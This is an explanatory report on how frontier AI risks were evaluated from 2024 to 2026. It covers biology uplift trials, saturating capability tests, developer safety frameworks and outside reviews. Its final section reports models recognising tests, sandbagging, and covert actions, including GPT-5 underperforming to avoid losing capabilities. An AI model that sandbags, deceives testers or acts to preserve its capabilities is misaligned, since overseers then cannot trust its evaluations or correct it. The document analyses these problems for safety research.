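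Novices with models did better than those without on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the eighth, a long virology design problem, they scored 53.4% and those without models scored 58.2%. Everyone had received the key scientific paper for that problem, which may have removed one of the models' main advantages, finding the right source. This result is less reliable than the other seven because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

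The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2% and novices using them scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the models scored 60.5% and the novices 42.2%. Novices who could have had a better answer rejected it, didn't ask for it or chose a worse one. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model 21.1%.

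Only ten people produced all of the study's written answers, everyone knew whether they were using AI, and a few found some of the public questions online. The gain was large enough that these weaknesses probably don't explain all of it. Nearly 90% of the people with models gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

### People at a bench

In July 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced a plan with Los Alamos National Laboratory to test GPT-4o, including its vision and voice features, in a real laboratory. OpenAI said its earlier written tasks did not fully measure the skill of doing an experiment. Writing that a sample needs mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, is much easier than doing it correctly. A beginner could also point a camera at an unfamiliar set-up and ask about it instead of describing it. Experts and novices would carry out safe, standard procedures,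 such as growing cells or inserting DNA into bacteria, as proxies for more dangerous work.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes early sessions in which volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with video, audio and text. The volunteers found it distracting. It interrupted them with questions, some disliked its voice, and the camera was hard to position. The model also repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Most volunteers ended up relying on the text, and the researchers switched to o1 with typed prompts. The published trial therefore did not measure uplift from vision or voice, though the researchers still expect both to be essential to a useful laboratory assistant.

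Ten of the laboratory's employees took part, none with bench experience. Five had o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. They had about three days to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. Three of the five with o1 finished on the first attempt, as did one of the five without it. If o1 made no difference, the o1 group would lead by at least this much about 26% of the time by chance. After those who had failed made a second attempt, four people with o1 and three without it had finished. Mass spectrometry, the final check, confirmed proinsulin for three people with o1 and two without it.

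Romero-Severson and colleagues say only that the results are consistent with uplift. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), a short public summary, goes further and says the findings show ways AI can raise novices' skills. The data don't support that much confidence, especially because staff helped people in both groups who got stuck. The pilot was more useful for learning how to design a trial. So many control participants succeeded that the model had little room to help. The researchers recommend procedures that few people can complete unaided, divided into parts so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next.

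*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, to use either the internet alone (76) or the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (77). The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no protocols, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

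The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a common laboratory virus and measuring RNA. The main outcome was completing the middle three, which together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with the models completed all three (5.2%), as did five without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

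Other results favoured the group with models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the later four tasks into 22 steps, the share of people who completed a step was higher in the group with models for 21 of them. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they designed after seeing the results, and estimated that the models raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

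### Why the bench results were weaker

The obvious explanation is tacit skill, the practical knowledge people learn by doing or watching. Both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. A video can show how to keep a culture free of contamination or what healthy cells look like, while a chatbot mostly has to describe these things in words.

Tacit skill does not explain why models helped more with some tasks than others. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, but more people managed it than expected, and the models appeared to help most with it. Models did badly in the DNA task, which involves more planning on a computer. They often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models ordered their first materials sooner than people without them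 but were no more likely to order the right ones. AISI had found the same weakness when it tested models alone. They could retrieve DNA sequences from databases but struggled to join them in the right order. The disappointing lab result was therefore partly due to gaps in the models' knowledge that a well-chosen computer test could have revealed.

Users also got less out of the models than they could have. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, although everyone had received four hours of training that covered vision tools. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. The novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues, who worked on computer-based tasks, also underused the models and misjudged when to trust an answer. When those using models said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time. In a laboratory,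 an error that would be caught immediately when marking a test may waste a week of work.

It is unclear whether using the models more would have helped. Hong and colleagues found no link between how much people used the models, or how many images they uploaded, and their success at growing cells, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. In AISI's internal laboratory studies, novices who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. The model may have helped them, or people whose experiments were going well may have had more reason to keep asking questions.

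The number of participants matters more in lab work because so few people finish. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the main sequence. With a success rate near 6%, their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If a model raised the chance of success in each of three tasks from 40% to 50%, the share of people completing all three would almost double, from 6.4% (0.4³) to 12.5% (0.5³). A trial of this size would probably miss that increase.

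The models were out of date by the time the results appeared. The trial ended in August 2025, and participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks of it. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026.

The way people work with models is changing too. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes LabOS, a system that uses a camera to track the wearer's hands and warns them when they reach for the wrong tube. If it works as described, it would provide some of the demonstration and correction that people in the 2025 trial got from videos or didn't get at all. People without bench skills could instead use a robotic laboratory. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had a model design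 experiments and revise them after machines had run them.

Models can also be far more useful to skilled people than to novices. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 improved the efficiency of a procedure for copying DNA 79-fold. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) explains that the model proposed changes, scientists carried them out, and the model used the results to propose more. This is the same type of procedure as the DNA task that most of the novices had failed. The result comes from a single procedure carried out by experts, so it provides little evidence about beginners, but it means that a null result for beginners cannot be extended to trained biologists.

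### Whether a null result is reassuring

The trial by Hong and colleagues gives good reason for some comfort. It tested what people could do, under conditions that were in several ways easier than an attacker's would be. Participants had a laboratory, materials and up to 156 hours, and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks. About 95% of those given models still failed, although the models were current and had no safety classifiers. Even at the top of the 95% interval, their success rate would be 2.62 times the internet group's 6.6%, or about 17%. One funder was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell these models, but the researchers had registered their main outcome in advance and the funders had no authority over the design.

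The case against is that this interval includes an increase from 6.6% to 17% in the share of untrained people who can produce a virus, which would be alarming. Averages can also hide the people of most concern. An attacker may be more determined than a paid student, work in a group, have some training or be unusually good at using models. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate "worst-case frontier risk".

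The objections are stronger if a developer uses the result to justify releasing a new model. The trial is fairly good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not make most beginners competent virologists within eight weeks. It is weak evidence about a moderate effect, and weaker still about later models or more skilled users. To make a null result stronger evidence, the developer would have to state in advance the largest increase it could accept and recruit enough people to detect it. With a baseline of 6.6% and a one-sided test at the 5% level, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling would require roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as in the largest trial so far.

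Developers cannot do this for every release. Romero-Severson and colleagues estimate that even modest laboratory studies take weeks to months. They also doubt that formal significance tests suit such studies, because people vary so much, and would rather record in detail where people go wrong and how the model changes that. They propose a few large trials to identify the steps at which a model helps. Developers could then run automated tests of those steps on each new model, using simulated video, audio and text. These tests would need regular checks against real laboratory work, because the steps that cause trouble can change quickly. For example, the imaginary red button had disappeared after a change of model and interface, before the pilot's ten participants started work.

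## When results could no longer rule a danger out, 2025 to 2026

Until 2025, developers mostly justified releasing a model by arguing that it could not cause a certain kind of harm, and so was safe whether or not its safeguards worked. This is called an inability argument. The evidence for it is that the model fails a proxy task, which is easier than the harmful task but necessary for it. For example, a model that cannot explain why an experiment with a harmless virus failed is unlikely to be able to guide a novice through making a dangerous one.

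The argument has four premises. The model must fail the easier task, and it must fail because it lacks the ability, not because of refusals, poor elicitation or sandbagging. The task must be one that an attacker cannot avoid. The result must also hold until the next round of testing, even as users find better prompts and tools.

Only the first of these premises had ever looked secure. Project Naptime had shown that better tools could raise a score substantially, experts could pick the wrong step, and Casagrande's comparison with older models suggested that a result in biology might hold for only a few months. Developers could tolerate these doubts while their models failed by a wide margin. In 2025, models began to pass the easier tasks, so the first premise no longer held either.

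Once models passed these tests, developers could no longer cite failure as evidence of safety. But a pass wasn't clear evidence of danger, because the tests were only proxies. Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass their test 95% of the time, and a harmless one 5% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to 0.6%. Two years later, the test is saturated. Even harmless models pass it 90% of the time, so a pass raises the estimate only from 10% to 10.5%.

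### Warning signs in March 2025

Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) describes a year of tests on four model releases, during which several of the easier tasks stopped being difficult for Claude. Within a year, Claude went from solving less than a quarter of a set of capture-the-flag tasks written for high-school competitions to solving nearly all of them. Anthropic also wrote its own tasks to check that Claude had not simply seen the answers in training. On Cybench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third of the tasks within five attempts, up from about 5% for Anthropic's best model a year earlier.

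In experiments Anthropic ran with Carnegie Mellon University, Claude still could not break into cyber ranges of about 50 machines and spread through them on its own. But with Incalmo, a set of tools that lets a model carry out an attack through simple instructions, Claude and other models replicated an attack similar to a known theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency. Claude's failure on its own was therefore reassuring only about attackers without such tools, and Anthropic expected that better reasoning might soon make the tools unnecessary.

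In biology, Claude went from scoring below expert virologists on troubleshooting questions to scoring comfortably above them. It also beat experts at planning how to clone DNA but remained worse than them at interpreting scientific figures. Anthropic then ran small trials in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with Claude seemed to do better than those with only the internet, but even the best plan made with Claude contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world. Some outside experts saw better knowledge of certain steps towards a weapon, while others thought the plans had too many critical errors to work.

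Anthropic concluded that its models could not reliably guide a novice through the key practical steps, but were getting closer to the threshold for stronger protections. The argument for safety now depended largely on errors the models had made in a few written plans. This argument was weak because a slightly better model might make fewer errors, and a user with some training might catch the rest.

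### Stronger protections without proof

Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under those stronger protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. They include better defences against theft of the model and filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled out that any earlier model had crossed the threshold. It decided that it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had crossed it.

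In July 2025, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI treated the system as having High capability in biology and chemistry and turned on the corresponding safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies acted because they had not shown that their systems were safe, although neither had demonstrated a danger.

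Ambiguous evidence can be enough to justify filters but not a pause in development, because a pause can cost much more. Let p be the chance that the model has crossed the danger threshold, L the average harm it would then cause, r the share of that harm a safeguard would prevent, and C the cost of the safeguard. A safeguard is worth having if p × r × L is greater than C. If L is 1,000 times the cost of the filters and they prevent half of the harm, they are worthwhile once p exceeds 0.2%, and few tests can show that p is lower than that. If a pause would cost 100 times as much as the filters and prevent all of the harm, it would be worthwhile only if p exceeded 10%.

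Later events gave the caution some support. In October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had seen concerning results in uplift trials and had blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

Once a developer can no longer rely on a model's inability to cause harm, it has to rely on safeguards, which can fail unnoticed. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biological-weapons filters had not covered some contractors' conversations with its models from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treats this as the most serious disclosure in Anthropic's August risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, says Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier.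 The company retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though no higher than "low". A capability test would not have found this problem, because the fault was in the filters.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

A developer can also set an alert threshold below the dangerous level, so that it has time to respond before a model gets there. Google DeepMind calls the dangerous levels critical capability levels, and sets alert thresholds below them to flag that a model might reach a critical level before the next assessment. The safety margin between the two has to cover both progress between tests and whatever the tests miss.

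Suppose the critical level is 80 on some scale, models gain three points a month, and the developer reassesses them every six months. Models would gain 18 points between assessments, and if poor elicitation could hide another seven, the alert should be set at 55. In practice, nobody knows the growth rate or the elicitation gap this precisely. An alert set very low will go off for harmless models, while one set high may leave too little time to prepare.

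Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives the results of the company's early-warning tests. The company runs these tests before the first public release of each new frontier model, and assesses later versions again if they have meaningful new abilities or perform materially better.

| Domain | Result for Gemini 3 Pro | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accurate and occasionally usable information, but generally too little detail or novelty to help attackers much | Not reached |
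| Hacking | Solved 11 of 12 hard challenges testing single skills, and 0 of 13 simulating whole attacks | Reached |
| Harmful manipulation | Changed people's views more than flashcards did, with no significant gain over Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not reached |
| AI research | Roughly doubled the scores of Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks, with little change on the others | Not reached |
| Undermining human control (exploratory) | Solved 3 of 11 situational-awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges | No formal criteria for accepting the risk |

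Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached a critical level in any domain, though the hacking assessment took an extra step. Google DeepMind had studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years and asked experts what each phase cost and how much of it AI could automate. It used this research to identify the skills that attackers would most want to automate, and worked with an outside company to write 50 challenges testing them. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest, up from six for Gemini 2.5 models. That score triggered the alert and left almost no room to measure further progress.

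Google DeepMind had expected this and had already commissioned 13 harder challenges, each requiring a multi-stage attack. It gave models between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counted a single success as a solution. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13. This is much better evidence than the near-perfect score on the old set, but if the new challenges were a random sample of such attacks, the model could still solve up to about 21% of similar ones, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/13)). The all-or-nothing score also doesn't show how far the model got in each attack.

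Biology is harder to judge. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had set off the alert for weapons, and Google DeepMind could rule out that it had reached the critical level only after more analysis. Gemini 3 Pro then scored significantly higher on LAB-Bench and about the same on the Virology Capabilities Test, yet it did not set off the alert. In between, Google DeepMind had revised its framework to estimate the additional harm a model might cause in the real world instead of looking mainly at its abilities. The missing alert probably reflects this change more than any difference between the models.

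The change makes sense because an attacker needs more than knowledge of laboratory work. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro might save trained people time but was of little use to less trained people, and sometimes hindered them. Google DeepMind also considered early results from a laboratory trial with beginners. The new threshold is more relevant but harder to assess precisely, and Google DeepMind describes its estimates of harm as highly uncertain because there is so little historical data.

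For AI research, Google DeepMind still argued that the model was not capable enough to be dangerous. It gave the model 16 two-hour attempts at each of five research-engineering tasks from RE-Bench, a public benchmark. These tasks cover only a small part of an AI researcher's job, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to speed up the whole field. The argument worked in November 2025 because the model's total score was still far below the alert threshold.

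The manipulation test involved 610 people, some of whom talked to a chatbot while others read flashcards with arguments about the same topic. Researchers measured changes in opinion and in behaviour, such as willingness to sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor but was not significantly more effective. Counting only the techniques would have suggested that the danger had increased.

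Google DeepMind kept a separate category for unclear results. If it cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it puts the model in this category and adds protections. This makes the precaution that Anthropic and OpenAI took in 2025 part of the procedure. The company still decides how much doubt is enough to put a model in the category.

### Tests that models had outgrown

METR's time horizons are reliable only if some of the tasks are much longer than those a model completes half the time. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a skilled person at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The longer tasks made the estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

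Claude Mythos Preview soon became too capable for even the larger collection of tasks to measure precisely. METR estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long. A model with a 50% chance of solving each of five tasks, trying each once, will solve at most one or at least four about 38% of the time. Results on those five tasks therefore cannot determine the horizon with any precision.

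The top of the interval is about 6.5 times the bottom, or 2.7 doublings. In METR's original research, the horizon doubled about every seven months, so the interval covers around 19 months of progress at that rate. METR had suggested a one-hour horizon as a cautious limit in 2024, though on a different scale. Mythos Preview was well past that limit, but METR could not tell by how much.

The horizon is also easy to misread. METR (2026) explains in a note on the horizon's limits that it does not measure how long a model can work by itself, since models usually finish tasks much faster than people do. One of the method's main authors thought many people overstated its precision.

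By June 2026, METR had stopped trying to place the newest model on the scale before its release. METR (2026) instead ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set a quick upper limit on the model's ability, but could not. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. It occasionally misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on these weaknesses, the general trend and a little information from Anthropic. The inference is plausible, but it assumes that a new model will not depart sharply from the trend, which is something a pre-release test is partly meant to check.

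Longer tasks take time to create. Timing three skilled people on a new 40-hour task takes 120 hours of work before a model has tried it. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Models can improve while this work is under way. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

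### Judgement in place of tests

Anthropic had the same problem with its own tests. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, says the model had saturated most of the automated tests of its ability to do AI research, so they no longer helped to rule out a dangerous level. Opus 4.6 had also saturated the hacking tests, solving nearly all of Cybench, although with more attempts per task than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been given a year earlier.

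Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better software around it, and reported that none thought it could. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines the company's wider argument that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

A survey has some advantages over a benchmark. Employees see the model fail at real work, including vague, months-long projects that nobody can turn into a test task. They can also notice when it needs constant correction. But 16 colleagues who use the same tools and talk to each other may make the same mistakes, and they work for a company with an interest in the answer.

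METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and Anthropic's framing of the questions, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". People also find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. In a separate METR survey, 349 technical workers typically reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR doubted that the gain was so large. METR's most important objection was to the question itself, because the argument overlooked the possibility that a model might greatly speed up AI research well before it could replace a researcher.

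METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the company's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating an important field of research since its release. The second reason is sensible in a review written three months later, but a developer deciding whether to release a model does not yet have that evidence.

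### Why Anthropic moved from fixed levels to risk reports

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions listed capability levels and the protections each required. Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place in time. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund identify the removal of this promise as a central change.

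The new policy keeps the existing protections, including ASL-3 for chemical and biological weapons, whatever other companies do. Most stronger measures, such as security that could stop a foreign government from stealing a model, become recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, in which it assesses the total risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it decided to proceed. A separate roadmap lists nonbinding safety goals.

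Anthropic also changed its next threshold for AI research. Under the old policy, the threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If a model had reached that threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a positive case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold is the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. This measures the danger more directly, but a model will reach it later, and Anthropic no longer promises to make the positive case.

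Anthropic's main reason was that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers might take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It also thought the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive protections or a pause. Unclear tests make this problem worse because they leave more room to choose the convenient answer.

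Anthropic also cited inconclusive biology tests. Its models had passed most of the quick ones, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and better models had appeared by the time they finished. Anthropic had added safeguards anyway, but found that such uncertain evidence did little to persuade governments or competitors to act.

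Critics see the same uncertainty as a reason to keep a promise to pause. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop when it could not provide enough assurance about risk. On this view, such a promise matters most when the tests are unclear. If a developer must stop only after someone has proved a danger, it benefits from bad tests and has less reason to pay for better ones. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended the changes as necessary for flexibility.

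Anthropic found fixed levels hard to apply because the tests were unclear, but its case for responding to that doubt with weaker commitments depends on the argument about competition. People who believe a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to less careful rivals have reason to prefer the new policy, while those who think a pause might bring in regulators or persuade rivals to slow down have reason to prefer the old one. Better capability tests would not settle this disagreement about how rivals and regulators would respond.

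Williams and Freund were mostly negative about the new policy at first but became more positive after studying it. They thought Anthropic would probably not have paused anyway, and a footnote in the old policy contained an escape clause that applied if competitors did not take similar measures. They preferred an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it might not keep. But they worried that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. Anthropic would also largely judge itself, since the policy requires outside review of a risk report only in narrow circumstances.

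Outside reviews in autumn 2026 tested how well this transparency worked. METR used extensive private data to examine the August report's section on automated research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

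Readers can see METR's conclusion but not most of what led to it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards from judgements that others cannot inspect. She also warns that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. A risk report can combine more kinds of evidence than a single threshold can, but it is harder to check.

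### The inability argument in METR's October review

Anthropic had piloted this kind of report before it adopted the new policy. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that its models' own misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating of this kind of risk from very low to low.

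Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating partly with an inability argument, that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. It also argues that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has not noticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. The report lists limitations, including that the models might be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes, that their abilities might change suddenly as the company trains larger models, and that evaluation awareness might be more common than it thinks.

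In principle, such an argument can still hold if one of its claims is wrong. But when Jurkovic and colleagues at METR reviewed Anthropic's argument in October 2026, they found that it depended mostly on one claim. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

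METR had therefore returned to an inability argument when neither its own hardest software tasks nor Anthropic's automated tests could put a firm limit on what the newest models could do. Its judgement may well be right, since models can still fail at long, poorly defined projects in ways that short tests do not measure. But the reassurance will weaken as models improve, even if the other risks stay the same. Suppose a catastrophe requires a misaligned model, enough ability and a failure of the safeguards, and each has an independent 10% chance. The total risk is then 0.1%, and it rises to 1% once a model certainly has the ability. The true increase could be larger, because a more capable model may also be better at getting past the safeguards.

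## Models that recognise tests or hold back, 2024 to 2026

METR's October 2026 judgement of Anthropic's models relied mainly on what the models could not do. A failed test supports that kind of judgement only if the model was trying. A model might behave differently because it recognises a test, or it might underperform on purpose. Both differ from the spurious failures and weak scaffolds that testers already looked for, and from refusals:

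| Reason for a low score | What testers usually see | What may raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Poor elicitation | Serious attempts that fail, for instance because a tool crashes | Better prompts, tools or training |
| Refusal | The model openly declines | A helpful-only version |
| Different behaviour in a recognised test | Results that don't match real use | A more realistic test |
| Sandbagging | Believable mistakes, or reasoning about the advantages of failing | Fine-tuning on the task |

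Evaluation awareness and sandbagging can occur separately. A model that recognises a test might try harder, and a developer could train a model to fail certain tasks even if the model has no notion of a test. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, warn that training a model to stop refusing openly might lead to something like sandbagging, where the model accepts dangerous requests and then does them badly. Testers could mistake such a model for a cooperative one with little ability.

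### Measuring evaluation awareness

The simplest way to check whether a model recognises tests is to show it some material and ask whether it came from a test. Researchers usually score the answers by AUROC, the chance that the model rates a random test example as more test-like than a random example of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), 12 models judged material from 13 benchmarks and scored above 0.75. On an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, the highest scores among nine frontier models were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks, the format of most hacking tests.

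Asking a model whether it is being tested shows only whether it can recognise a test, so researchers read its reasoning to see whether it considers this unprompted. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded in 48% of runs, and recognised a test of its alignment or ethics in 14%. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

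The two results come from different tests, and considering that a task might be a test is weaker than recognising that it is one. The 96% would also be more informative alongside a figure for ordinary use. If the model had the same thought in 90% of real tasks, it would barely distinguish tests from real work. A model can also be wrong about whether its situation is real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 often reasoned that real people were part of a simulation.

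A model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. *EvalDetectBench* cites a finding that models without a reasoning mode mention tests in under 1% of cases, though their behaviour doesn't clearly suggest they are unaware of them. Researchers therefore also look at models' internal activity. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of a model's internal signals to predict whether a prompt came from a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes separated test prompts from real ones in all six open-weight models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The probes may partly detect the formatting of test questions, so this result doesn't prove that the models understood they were in a test.

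Anthropic tries to link internal signals to behaviour. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from its automated behavioural audits, and a second model scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the signals connect awareness of a test to a specific choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the share of transcripts with such scores: 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives about 29% for the earlier Mythos Preview, but this figure counts all transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test, whether or not this affected a choice.

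These methods measure more than one trait. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures across 37 models and found a significant correlation in only one of 15 pairs. The models best at detecting tests were the least swayed by how a harmful request was framed. A model that rarely mentions tests might therefore still have a strong internal signal that it is being tested, so testers need to state which measure they mean.

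### Whether recognition lowers a capability score

Recognising a test changes a model's score only if the model acts on that recognition. Let s be the model's true success rate, a the share of attempts in which it recognises the test, and h the share of those in which it then fails on purpose. The measured success rate is s(1 − ah). Suppose the true rate is 50% and the model recognises the test in 96% of attempts. It will score 49.5% if it fails on purpose in 1% of those attempts, and 26% if it does so in half of them.

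Repeated attempts help if the model holds back at random, but not if it holds back every time. In the random case, a measured success rate of 26% gives ten attempts about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.74^10).

Researchers have many estimates of a but few of h, and most of the evidence on h concerns behaviour such as deception, where the effect is still difficult to establish. Apollo first reported that GPT-5 deceived less often in runs where it recognised an alignment test, which suggested that it was behaving well because of the test. In a later analysis with better grading, GPT-5 still mentioned an alignment test half as often in runs with deception as in runs overall (7.2% against 14.4%). But Apollo found that differences between the test scenarios explained this gap. Most individual scenarios showed no significant link, so Apollo no longer considered the correlation clear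 evidence.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. In one scenario, the model recognises the test in 30% of runs and deceives in 1%. In another, the figures are 2% and 6%. Recognition has no effect on deception in either scenario. But when equal numbers of runs from both are pooled, the model deceives in about 1.3% of the runs where it recognised the test and 3.9% of the others.

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two further studies that suggest caution about extending behavioural results to capability tests. One found that models were more sensitive to safety evaluations than to capability evaluations. The other found that evaluation awareness expressed in a model's reasoning had a limited effect on its behaviour.

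There is also reason to expect models that recognise a test to behave differently in alignment and capability tests, because developers train them both to behave well and to solve problems. A model that recognises an alignment test and behaves well is doing what training rewarded, whereas a model that deliberately fails a capability test is going against its training and needs some reason to do so. A dangerous-capability evaluation might provide one, because a high score could lead the developer to restrict the model or remove an ability.

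In Apollo's tests, GPT-5 occasionally sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities that would help it pursue a long-term goal. The tests were designed to look for deception, so they show that GPT-5 can sandbag, but not that sandbagging lowered its scores in biology or hacking.

Apollo also found that, across 24 scenarios, the helpful-only version of GPT-5 took covert actions 28.4% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary version. Most of these actions did not involve hiding an ability, but testers cannot assume that a model trained not to refuse will be honest with them.

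*Propensities Please* (2026) sets out a more direct experiment. A model answers harmless data-analysis questions after reading a note that presents them as part of a fictional dangerous-capability evaluation, in which success supposedly shows that it could falsify research. The researchers then fine-tune the model on synthetic documents that support this story and check whether its score falls. Because the questions stay the same, a fall would be evidence about h, provided the extra training had not damaged the model's general ability.

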